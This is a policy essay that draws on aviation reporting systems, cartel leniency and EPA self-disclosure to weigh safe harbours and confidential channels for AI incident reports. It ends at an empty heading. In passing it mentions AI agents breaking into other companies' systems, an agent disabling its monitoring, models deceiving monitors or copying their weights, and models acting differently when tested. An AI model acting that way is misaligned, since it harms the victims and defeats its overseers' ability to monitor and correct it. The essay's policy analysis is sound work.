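On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in a storm. They descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In AOPA's *Secret is safe*, Linda Connell, who ran NASA's reporting system until 2018, says that United also told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which didn't know what to do with the information.

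In May 1975 the FAA began collecting incident reports. It promised not to discipline people who reported promptly, with exceptions such as crimes, accidents and reckless flying. But aviation workers distrusted an agency that could also punish them, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote while directing NASA's reporting system. Connell says the FAA received no reports in six months. The main pilots' union told the FAA that it couldn't be the one to receive the reports, and suggested NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

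NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on April 15, 1976, and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, one of its founders. Sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA probably explains much of the increase over the FAA's earlier program. It may not explain all of it, because Connell says that the FAA's deputy administrator insisted on strong immunity for the new system.

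### What happens to a report

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report with NASA online or by post. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, in both cases with the reporter's name still attached.

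An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then stamps the identification strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It removes the names of people and companies, often replaces the airport's name with "ZZZ", and later destroys the original report. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA sends an anonymised alert to whoever could fix it. About 7 percent of reports end up in a public database, according to AOPA.

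The FAA may still hear about a mistake from someone else. Suppose a pilot accidentally flies below an assigned altitude and a controller reports it. The FAA can record a violation, but according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the pilot lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
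- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when the pilot noticed it or should have noticed it.

The returned strip proves that the pilot reported in time.

This waiver is separate from the FAA's promise not to use the reports themselves in enforcement, except for crimes and accidents. The agency wrote that promise into a regulation in 1979, the same year it narrowed the waiver. Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without the waiver but could not succeed without the promise. He also thought the original, broader waiver would eventually have brought down the system, because the FAA still had rules to enforce.

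In its early days the system received about 400 reports a month. It now generally receives more than 10,000, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of those, and air traffic controllers sent 266. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. According to AOPA, about 42 percent of reports have nothing to do with breaking a rule, so not everyone files for protection.

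### Schemes for airlines and their staff

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to their own company. A committee with one member each from the company, the union or employee group, and the FAA reviews each report. The committee decides by consensus whether to accept a report and what should follow, such as extra training, which stays out of the employee's personnel file. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA member decides whether to accept the report, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020).

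The FAA takes no action over violations in accepted reports. The committee rejects reports of certain serious misconduct, such as crimes and intentional falsification. It may invite a colleague named in a report to file their own. If the colleague doesn't, the FAA member refers the possible violation for investigation. So a mechanic who suspects a co-worker has already reported their shared mistake has good reason to report it too.

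Companies report through a separate program, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. If an airline discovers that it has broken a rule, tells the FAA and fixes the problem promptly, the FAA forgoes a penalty. The company can still qualify after the FAA has learned of the violation from an employee's ASAP report, so it has less reason to discourage staff from reporting. The FAA also protects these disclosures from public release, and has extended that protection to manufacturers and holders of approved designs, according to the FAA's *Designation of Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP) Information As Protected* (2016).

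Keeping a report secret doesn't by itself protect the reporter from punishment. Under the FAA's regulation on protected information (*title 14 part 193*), a separate policy or rule has to limit how the agency may use a report in enforcement.

On October 28, 2026, the FAA finalised an order that protects more voluntary safety information from public release. It covers safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records shared through the US Aviation Safety Team, a government-industry partnership, according to AVweb. The protection can last indefinitely but excludes possible crimes, intentional falsification and reckless conduct. The order does not replace ASRS, and the FAA can still publish anonymised or combined information.

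The FAA argued that companies would withhold sensitive information if the public might see it, and that early reports could be incomplete or unreliable. The proposal behind the order, the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), would protect records of whether companies have adopted the team's recommended fixes, which are voluntary. Secrecy may bring in more reports but makes it harder for outsiders to see whether anyone acted on them.

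### Do the schemes make flying safer?

NASA can point to specific hazards that were fixed after pilots reported them. When mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert dazzled pilots, ASRS issued an alert, and the plant eventually changed how it positioned the mirrors. Reports also contributed to the rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical stages of flight. In the system's first quarter, NASA sent 130 alerts and received replies about 108 of them. Action was under way on 70, according to Billings.

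It is much harder to show that the schemes prevent accidents. NASA itself says that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. US airline crashes became much rarer over the same decades, but airlines also gained more reliable aircraft, better training and automatic warnings of terrain and other planes. It is hard to separate the effect of non-punitive reporting from the effects of these other changes, because there was no comparable American airline industry without it.

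The number of reports doesn't settle the question either. Suppose pilots make 1,000 mistakes one year and report 200 of them. If reports rise to 400 the next year, pilots may have made 1,000 mistakes again and reported twice the share, or made 2,000 and reported the same share. ASRS analysts may not contact other people to check a report, and NASA acknowledges in *ASRS*, its paper on confidential reporting, that voluntary reports are not a representative sample. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic cut air traffic.

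Recorded errors by US air traffic controllers rose 53 percent, from 1,234 in the 2009 fiscal year to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed this to a new non-punitive scheme that encouraged controllers to report. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found that errors had also risen by 39 percent at the centres that handle high-altitude traffic, where automatic systems had been detecting them for years. At least part of the increase therefore seems to have been a real rise in errors.

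AI developers could similarly check what staff report against what automated monitors find in the logs. Without this check, it would be unclear whether a developer that published twice as many incidents as its rival was more candid or had worse models.

### How voluntary disclosure failed at Southwest Airlines

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The planes had made almost 60,000 flights since the inspections fell due. Southwest should then have grounded the planes until it had inspected them, because the FAA's disclosure programme protects a company only if it stops the violation.

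Instead, the planes made another 1,451 flights over nine days. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline had encouraged it to file a voluntary disclosure and let the planes keep flying. When mechanics inspected the planes, they found cracks in several.

The case became public because two other FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, took their concerns to Congress. In March 2008 the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the following year. The inspector general blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between the FAA office and the airline and recommended that a second official review disclosures before the agency accepted them.

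The reporting programme worked in that Southwest disclosed its fault, but the regulator then wrongly treated the disclosure as a substitute for grounding the planes. An AI regulator that had promised a developer leniency might make the same mistake, especially if its officials depended on the developer for information and didn't want to seem ungrateful.

### Pilots who hide illness

A pilot can't fly without a medical certificate, and a pilot who reports depression or chest pain can lose it. Non-punitive reporting doesn't remove this risk. The ASRS waiver excludes anything that reveals a lack of qualification, and an ASAP committee that learns of a medical problem must tell an FAA flight surgeon immediately. These rules are sensible because they help keep unfit pilots from flying, but they also leave pilots with a reason to hide medical problems.

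William Hoffman, a neurologist, and his colleagues surveyed 3,765 US pilots and published the results in 2022. Of those pilots, 56 percent said they had avoided healthcare in some way because they feared losing their certificate. About 46 percent had sought medical care informally, and 27 percent had withheld or misrepresented information on a written health questionnaire. The pilots were not a random sample, and those who had worried about their certificates may have been more likely to respond. Even if the true share were half as large, it would be more than a quarter of pilots.

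In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board, including himself. Doctors had judged him unfit to work, but he hid this from the airline. French investigators listed his probable fear of losing the right to fly among the factors that kept him from coming forward.

One way to reduce the fear is to give pilots a way to return to flying. In 2010 the FAA began to let pilots fly while taking certain antidepressants, after a period of stable treatment. For six months it also promised not to penalise pilots who admitted they had previously hidden depression or antidepressant use. Hoffman's results from 12 years later show that the problem remained, although it might have been worse without these changes.

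### Why the 737 MAX still had to stay on the ground

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. In 2016 a Boeing technical pilot learned that it could act at much lower speeds than the company had told the FAA group responsible for pilot training. Nobody corrected the group's information, and the group left MCAS out of its report on what pilots needed to learn, so airlines' manuals didn't explain the system.

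Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep the training short, because it had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him.

The first crash, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the motor that adjusts the tail's trim. But their written report left out important details, including the warnings they had received and how they had regained control. As with the United flight before the TWA crash, information about a near miss didn't reach the people who needed it.

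US pilots used ASRS to complain about the MAX after the first crash. One called the flight manual "criminally insufficient". Before the crash, though, most pilots couldn't have reported a problem with software they had never heard of, and the people at Boeing who knew about it didn't come forward.

Better reporting might not have been enough. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix it. The agency sent pilots instructions and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people. Within days regulators around the world had grounded the MAX, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

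### AI has too few developers for anonymity

ASRS can keep a pilot anonymous among thousands of others. But only a handful of companies train the most capable American models, so a report about an agent that entered a Medicare portal or filed visa applications would identify one of them as soon as the incident became known. Outsiders could often guess which company it was even sooner, as Transluce's researchers did with some of OpenAI's agents.

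Removing more detail would make the reporter harder to identify but the report less useful. Other developers would learn almost nothing from "An agent escaped from a test." They would need to know how it got out, what it was trying to do and whether its training could have taught it to behave that way. Developers could publish faults in combined yearly summaries, but those would arrive too late to prevent the same incident elsewhere.

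More realistically, the recipient would know which developer reported and keep that from everyone else. The developer would then have to trust the recipient to resist pressure from officials. NASA avoids much of that pressure by returning the identity strip to the reporter and destroying the original report, which leaves little for anyone to demand. A recipient that followed a dangerous AI model over time could hardly do the same, because it would need to know whose model it was.

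### The reporter is often a company

A pilot who reports an error usually made it, and retraining may solve the problem. An AI incident can involve hundreds of people and a model that none of them instructed to misbehave. Lawyers and executives consider how much the company stands to lose before it decides whether to report. According to NASA's paper, even an airline running its own reporting scheme may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or helps its competitors.

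The waiver also requires that a violation be inadvertent. A developer may not have meant its agent to break into another company, so the first incident could qualify. But if staff see the warning signs and carry on, they are acting deliberately. OpenAI's restart of its hacking evaluations days before the Hugging Face break-in is a borderline case, because its staff didn't yet know that its own agents had taken over a server. Any protection for companies would have to specify whether such a restart counts as inadvertent. The Southwest case suggests that the protection should end if a company keeps running a system it knows to be faulty.

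ASAP would also be hard to copy because its committees rely on three parties with different interests. AI developers generally have no staff union that could appoint a member, and no US agency has inspectors who know each developer's systems as FAA inspectors know an airline's. A committee of the company's own managers would be much like OpenAI's existing disclosure framework.

### The fault may lie in every copy

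Human errors appear in more than 70 percent of ASRS reports, according to Reynard, whose figure dates from the system's first two decades. A tired pilot's mistake is little evidence of whether other pilots are safe, but a report about one AI agent can raise doubts about every copy of its model and the rest of the model family.

Design faults are a closer equivalent in aviation, and regulators don't rely on leniency to deal with them. US rules require manufacturers to report certain serious defects within 24 hours of identifying them. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying a type of aircraft. Most directives let planes keep flying if operators do the work by a deadline. The directive that Southwest missed required repeated fuselage inspections.

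This range of responses is worth copying because an inspection order gives a regulator an option between grounding the whole fleet and doing nothing. For AI, an equivalent order could require a developer to test every related model for a fault and, until the results come in, limit the tools those models can use or add monitoring. A developer might report more readily if it expected that response rather than a withdrawal. Confirming that a model had been fixed would still be harder than checking the repair of a cracked fuselage.

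### A report can itself be the reason for withdrawal

Airlines face a similar problem. According to AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*, the FAA can refuse a voluntary disclosure if it thinks the violation raises doubts about whether the company is fit to operate, and can then shut the company down. Each of the schemes similarly forgives errors by people who are fit to fly, but makes no promise to those whose reports show that they are unfit.

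Withdrawing an AI model means judging it unfit. If a developer reports that its model deceives its monitors, the report is evidence that the model shouldn't be in service, and no regulator could responsibly promise to ignore it. The incidents that developers have most reason to hide would therefore fall into the category that aviation excludes from non-punitive reporting. Developers might behave more like the pilots in Hoffman's survey than like the thousands who write to NASA each month.

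A waiver alone would also achieve little, because fines and liability made up less than 2 percent of the cost of reporting in the earlier example of the $20 billion model family.

### Engineers and near misses

Aviation's approach would carry over more easily to reports by individual engineers than to reports by companies. An engineer doesn't own the model family, so withdrawal would cost them far less than their employer, although staff with shares would lose something. Engineers also rarely need the FAA's kind of waiver, because they probably haven't broken any rule. They are more likely to fear that the company will fire or sue them, which a regulator's promise can't prevent without whistleblower protection laws. The 42 percent of ASRS reports that involve no infraction suggest that many people will report a hazard without immunity if they trust the recipient.

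Hiding the engineer's identity would still be difficult if only a dozen people had seen the incident. A recipient could delay passing on a report, or wait until several people had reported similar problems. It could also remove the company's name, as NASA does. The report would then help other developers check their own models, but it wouldn't reveal to the public which company had the fault or force that company to admit it. If the recipient named the company, developers would treat the scheme as a channel for whistleblowers and might restrict who could see their incident logs.

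Near misses are the other promising area. Anthropic's accidental break-ins, which began in April 2026, came from a badly configured test of hacking skill. In May, Google's model broke into three companies during another such test. If someone had noticed the April incident at once and a shared reporting system had existed, a warning might have reached Google in time. Sharing it would have harmed Anthropic little, because a badly configured test doesn't show that a model family is unsafe.

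Leniency can also make more difference when the incident is a near miss. Suppose reporting one brings the same $0.1 billion in fines and liability but only a 1 percent chance of losing the $20 billion model family. Reporting then costs $0.3 billion on average, and waiving the fines and liability cuts this by a third. The developer might well accept the remaining risk in return for warnings from its competitors.

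Some AI near misses, however, are more alarming than actual incidents. An agent that quietly disables its monitoring in a sealed test harms nobody, but that may be stronger evidence about the model's character than a break-in caused by a badly configured network. A developer would have as much reason to hide that near miss as a serious accident. A scheme modelled on ASRS would therefore probably collect many reports of faulty test environments, missed alerts and overly broad permissions, but far fewer reports of models deceiving their developers.

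## What could a safe harbour or confidential channel for AI incidents promise?

A safe harbour is a legal promise that people or companies who meet stated conditions will not face certain penalties or liability. A confidential channel sends reports to a recipient who may not publish them, or may use them only for stated purposes. In autumn 2026, US officials and policy researchers were considering both as ways to get more incidents reported. Each works by removing something the reporter fears, but a law can remove some of an AI developer's fears much more easily than others.

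### What a law can waive

| What the developer fears | What a law could promise | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | No fine for a report that meets the conditions | Fines from other countries' regulators |
| Lawsuits | A cap on damages, or a ban on using the report as evidence | Victims could sue with evidence of their own |
| Publicity | Secrecy for the report | Victims, journalists and staff could still talk |
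| Loss of secrets | Limits on who may see technical details | Leaks |
| Withdrawal | Limits on when the government orders one | Customers and cloud companies could drop the model anyway |

Fines and lawsuits are the easiest to waive, but in the earlier example with invented figures, waiving them makes little difference for a large model family. The threshold is the chance of exposure below which hiding an incident costs less than reporting it. Different promises would change it as follows.

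| Promise to developers that report | Threshold, one model worth $1 billion | Threshold, a family worth $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| No fines or liability | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Chance of withdrawal cut from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Chance of withdrawal cut from 0.3 to 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

When a whole model family is at stake, waiving all fines and liability saves the developer $0.1 billion of the $6.1 billion it expects reporting to cost, so a developer that put the chance of exposure at 35 percent would still hide the incident. The waiver is more useful when only a single model is at stake, because fines and liability then make up a quarter of the cost of reporting.

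A waiver would also matter more if liability were larger. Suppose the owner of the $20 billion family would owe $5 billion in lawsuits whether it reported the incident or was caught hiding it. The threshold is then 0.61. If a safe harbour spares only those who report, the threshold falls to 0.33, and the developer that expects a 35 percent chance of exposure does slightly better to report. A safe harbour therefore works best alongside heavy liability for developers that hide incidents, and does little when liability is small.

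### The promise no government should make

Reducing the chance that a model is withdrawn has a much bigger effect, but a government can't promise to leave all reported models alone because some will be dangerous.

Suppose 100 developers each report a fault in a $20 billion family, and officials withdraw 30 of the families, of which 10 are dangerous and 20 are safe enough to keep. If officials tested the families carefully first, they would withdraw only the 10 dangerous ones, lowering the chance of withdrawal to 0.1 and the threshold to 0.16. To lower the threshold to 0.08, they would have to leave five dangerous families in service.

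Promising to cap the number of withdrawals sounds worse than promising only to test first, but it could remove more dangerous models. Suppose there are 100 developers and 10 dangerous model families, and developers put the chance of exposure at 12 percent. If officials promise only to test first, developers hide their faults, and about one dangerous family comes to light. If officials promise to withdraw no more than five families, all 100 developers report, and five dangerous families go out of service.

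But officials could hardly keep that promise. Once they knew a particular model was dangerous, they would come under enormous pressure to act, and they would be right to. Developers would expect this, just as a country deciding whether to report an outbreak expects its neighbours to close their borders whatever they promised.

The argument also assumes that developers know only the average risk. A developer that has already tested its models and found the fault in all of them expects officials to find it too. If withdrawal is certain after either a report or exposure, reporting costs $20.1 billion and exposure costs $21 billion, so hiding is cheaper unless the chance of exposure is above 96 percent. A promise to investigate fairly will attract developers who believe their models are sound, but it gives almost no incentive to a developer that knows all its models have the fault. That developer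 would have to be motivated by fear of exposure or of the harm its models might still do.

That leaves a government with a narrower promise it can honestly make, which is to avoid withdrawals that the evidence doesn't justify.

### Reporting to someone who can't withdraw the model

One way to avoid a hasty withdrawal is to send reports to a recipient with no power to order one, as pilots do when they report to NASA instead of their regulator. A developer's decision whether to report would then depend on how likely the report was to leak, or to alarm the recipient enough that it told someone who could act.

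Suppose a confidential report has a 2 percent chance of itself leading to the withdrawal of the $20 billion family. The incident is also as likely to come out some other way as if the developer had hidden it, which is 35 percent. If outsiders then treat the developer as leniently as one that reported openly, a confidential report costs $2.6 billion on average, compared with $4.55 billion for hiding and $6.1 billion for an open report. The confidential report costs less than hiding whenever the chance of exposure is above about 7 percent. If the chance that the report itself leads to withdrawal is 10 percent instead of 2, exposure has to be at least 30 percent likely, so the scheme depends heavily on the recipient's discretion.

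The recipient would still need a rule for breaking confidence when a model posed an imminent danger, and that rule would inevitably cover the incidents developers most want to hide. The rule could at least list specific incidents, such as a model having copied its own weights to an outside server, so that developers could predict what the recipient would do. They couldn't predict this from a phrase like "serious risk to public safety", which might cover anything.

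Confidentiality also limits what a report can achieve. A recipient without enforcement powers can offer advice, compare the incident with others and warn other developers, but it can't make anyone stop using a faulty model.

### Investigating before acting

A government could keep its power to withdraw models but promise not to use it until independent testers had examined the fault. The Fable 5 order shows why this might matter to a developer, because Anthropic could respond with test results only after the order took effect.

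A dangerous model might do harm during an investigation, so officials could pair the pledge with the temporary limits on tools suggested earlier. Suppose these limits cost the owner of the $20 billion family $0.5 billion and testing cuts the chance of withdrawal to 0.1. The threshold is then 0.20, compared with 0.47 if officials act at once. A deadline for the testing would also help, since a developer may fear an open-ended investigation almost as much as a withdrawal.

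The pledge would need an exception for emergencies, and officials who wanted to act quickly could call almost anything an emergency. The exception would be harder to abuse if they had to give written reasons within a few days and a court could review them. The testing also has to be reliable. The experiments on retraining showed that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so officials could clear a dangerous family even after a careful investigation.

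### Keeping the report out of court

Hoefer describes how legal risk discourages candour. A useful report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Lawyers who expect the report to be used in court will advise the company to write a vague one.

US law already protects some incident reports. A 2005 patient safety law lets hospitals send reports of medical errors to specialised organisations that look for patterns, and courts generally can't order anyone to hand over those reports or the analysis behind them. Medical records stay available, so a patient who sues can still find out what happened. A 2002 law on critical infrastructure restricts the use of voluntarily submitted security information in civil lawsuits.

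An AI law could draw the same line by protecting the developer's analysis of why an agent misbehaved, while leaving the logs, the agent's instructions and the date of each alert open to the courts. Engineers could then speculate freely about causes without hiding facts from a victim. The line would not always be clear, because in a long investigation, choosing which logs to keep and how to summarise them is itself a kind of analysis.

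### Rewarding the first to report

Competition authorities have the most experience of offering leniency in return for confessions. Companies in a cartel secretly agree to fix prices, and each can prove the others' guilt. Since 1978 the US Justice Department has offered leniency to the first company to confess, but for 15 years it received only about one application a year. In 1993 it made leniency automatic for a company that came forward before an investigation began and met the conditions, allowed a company to qualify even after an investigation had started, and protected cooperating employees of companies that came forward early. Within a few years the department was receiving more than one application a month.

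A company that reports its own wrongdoing can avoid a large fine. In 1999 the French company Rhône-Poulenc escaped criminal fines for its part in a worldwide vitamin cartel that it had helped to expose. Two other members, Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF, paid fines of $500 million and $225 million.

More confessions might mean only that there were more cartels to confess to. To test this, the economist Nathan Miller studied the number of cartels the US Justice Department discovered between 1985 and 2005. Discoveries jumped after the 1993 leniency reform and then fell below their earlier level, which is what we would expect if the reform first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. In his 2009 study, he estimated that the rate of detection rose by about 60 percent and the rate of cartel formation fell by about the same amount. Nobody can count the cartels that escape detection,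 so these figures depend on his model. Steffen Brenner's study of the EU's 1996 leniency scheme, also from 2009, found that the scheme shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but it found no clear sign that the scheme made cartels less stable.

The cartel evidence is encouraging in one respect. Companies confess even though they then have to leave the cartel and give up its illegal profits, which is a little like giving up a profitable model. They do so mainly because a partner might confess first and because their executives risk up to 10 years in prison.

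An AI developer that has an incident in a sealed test has no partner who could report it first. It has a reason to race to report only when someone else has the same evidence, such as an outside tester, a cloud company or another developer with the same fault. Meta, Google and Anthropic all had test environments that were wrongly connected to the internet. If full protection had gone only to the first of them to report, with less for any that came forward within the next month, Google would have had a reason to report in August instead of waiting until September. Limiting protection to one company, as cartel law does, would be a mistake here, because a second cartel member mostly confirms what investigators already know, while a second developer reveals that a fault has spread to another model family.

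Private lawsuits can undo the benefit of leniency. Leniency applications fell by more than half in the years after 2015 across the countries the OECD tracks, and one common explanation is that companies feared confessing could lead customers to sue them for damages. Under a 2004 US law meant to reduce this risk, a cartel member that wins leniency and helps the victims with their case pays only for the damage from its own sales, while each of the others can owe three times the damage done by the whole cartel.

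### Losing protection by reporting late or falsely

Conditions make a safe harbour harder to abuse, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) attaches many to its own. Since 1995 it has offered to drop the punitive part of a fine for companies that find their own violations. Under the current terms, a company must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and generally correct it within 60. The EPA can waive the whole punitive part if the company found the violation through a regular system of checks, or 75 percent if it found it by chance. It can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. It offers nothing for repeat violations, or for those that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger.

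By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. The telephone company GTE reported 600 violations at 314 sites and settled for about $52,000.

But when Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared these violations in 2004 with those the EPA had found through its ordinary enforcement, they concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Many were failures to file paperwork. The formula would predict this, since the EPA's offer excluded the most serious cases and a company with a grave violation had more to lose.

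Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Short and Toffel later found that facilities that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Those facilities may have been improving anyway, so it is less certain that the scheme caused the improvement.

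An AI safe harbour could borrow most of these conditions:

- **Deadline.** Protection would depend on a short first notice within days and a full account later. OpenAI said that it had waited to finish its investigation before telling Australia about the Medicare breach, and a two-stage deadline would remove that excuse.
- **Discovery.** The deadline would run from when the developer should have noticed the incident, as the FAA's does for pilots, so that leaving alerts unread gains it nothing.
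- **Honesty.** A developer that knowingly misstated what happened, deleted logs or destroyed the old version of the model would lose its protection.
- **Correction.** It would also lose protection if it kept running the system without fixing the fault or adding the safeguards it had agreed to.

Strict conditions can deter reporting, because a developer that isn't sure it will qualify can't count on the protection. The Justice Department's scheme was not widely used until it became largely automatic. Conditions that a lawyer can check quickly, such as a date and a list of preserved files, would probably deter fewer reporters than a requirement to have acted "responsibly".

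### The channels that existed by November 2026

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA set up ways to share information on incidents and near misses with the three agencies. According to Hoefer, it also asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what agents did, look for the root cause and write a report afterwards. But voluntary guidance can't stop a court from demanding any of these documents. Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official and vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for the task force's separate early-warning channel. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

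None of the three agencies can order a model off the market, but each belongs to a department that has used a power of that kind or may gain one. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose export control bureau suspended Fable 5. NSA is part of the Defense Department, which labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, whose secretary could order shutdowns if Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act. A developer would have to believe that a report to one of these agencies would not reach the rest of its department.

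Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 it announced that its six members at the time, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities in AI models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. A control incident fits these categories only loosely, since the agreement concentrates on what attackers might do with a model. Under the agreement, a developer's competitors would also learn of an incident before the government or any victim did. Those competitors have a reason to keep quiet, because each may need the same favour, but the earlier comparison of rivals suggests that one of them could gain by privately telling officials.

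A third arrangement excludes the public altogether. In the summer of 2026 the White House drew up a voluntary process for reviewing powerful models before release. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* objects that only the participating companies know its details. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the process has no procedure for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before its release, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. Secrecy could be worth accepting in return for reports that a government would not otherwise receive, but the public can't judge that exchange without knowing what the companies have agreed to report.

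GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. It also recommends requiring developers to plan how to fix each failure, checking that they have fixed it, and sharing the lessons across the industry. These additions are sensible because a safe harbour alone rewards developers for reporting even if they fix nothing. A pilot also makes sense because the evidence is limited. It could begin with near misses from badly configured tests, where withdrawal is unlikely and a waiver makes the most difference.

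Britain is at an earlier stage. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that on October 12 the government said it would consider how to identify and report near misses to learn from them quickly. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. The institute could be well placed to receive reports, since it is not a regulator and already tests models from several companies.

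US Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Such a board could keep investigations separate from decisions about penalties, provided Congress gave it no power to impose penalties.

### The task force's offer of 12 months' leniency

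On November 12 the Super Intelligence Force met at the White House and discussed easing the legal consequences of cyber incidents. News reports disagree about whom the force meant to protect.

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a Bloomberg article in which an unnamed official said the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for serious security incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer. The article presented the aim as getting AI companies to report such incidents. That would be a striking change from October, when the same task force warned developers that it would not tolerate late reports.

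Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, described a narrower discussion by the task force about how to let providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Michael spoke separately about progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents.

The task force's statement of November 13 fits the Reuters version better. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, describes it as at least 12 months of leniency for organisations hit by AI-powered attacks. The task force argued that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing". Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, also describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. Bloomberg's account may have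 combined two items from the same meeting.

If the offer is only for victims, it would have helped Hugging Face after the July break-in but not OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. An AI developer would qualify only if someone attacked its own systems. Uren considers leniency reasonable in the short term, since it would be perverse to punish a company for security that was adequate a year earlier. That reasoning doesn't extend to a developer that failed to control its own agent.

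Even in Bloomberg's version, the offer would lower the threshold for the $20 billion family only from 0.47 to 0.46, and probably by less, because the task force can ask agencies to hold back but can't stop customers from suing or states from acting. California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI companies, is a member, but the task force's requests don't bind his agency. Because of the time limit, a developer that reported an incident in the eleventh month could face enforcement in the thirteenth, unless the protection covered every incident reported during the year, however long the case took.

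The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that exchange information about digital threats, was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA. Congress wrote it for attacks on computer networks, so it is unclear how far it would cover a developer's account of its own model's behaviour. If it expired, though, companies would have one less reason to think a promise of protection will last.

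### Does protection shield negligence?

Critics of safe harbours argue that a company that escapes punishment will take less care. One answer is Kaplow and Shavell's sure penalty for those who confess, and the example with $5 billion in lawsuits shows how it could work. At a 35 percent chance of exposure, a developer without a safe harbour hides the incident, at an average cost of $6.3 billion. With the safe harbour, it reports the incident, at a cost of $6 billion. An incident costs the developer almost as much as before, so it has almost as much reason to prevent one.

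This works because the risk of withdrawal remains. A law that removed that risk as well would leave a developer little reason to be careful. Excluding repeated incidents and reckless conduct from protection helps somewhat, but a developer may then hide an incident for fear that a court will call it reckless.

Victims have a stronger complaint, because if a law bars lawsuits over reported incidents, a company like Hugging Face pays for cleaning up after someone else's agent. The cartel rule of 2004 is a better model, because it rewards a confessing company for helping its victims recover their losses. An AI law could likewise spare a developer punitive damages if it promptly told the people affected, gave them its logs and paid for the actual damage. The duty to warn victims must apply even when a developer reports through a confidential channel, because an organisation can't change its passwords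 or check its records if the only people who know about a break-in have promised to keep it secret.

The public also needs some of this information to decide which products to trust and which laws to support. A recipient could publish each report after a set delay, once the developer had fixed the fault, or publish yearly totals by company and severity. Delayed publication would make the scheme less attractive to developers, because a report published six months later can still lead to a model's withdrawal. By then, however, the developer could show what it had done about the fault.

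### Can developers trust the officials who receive the reports?

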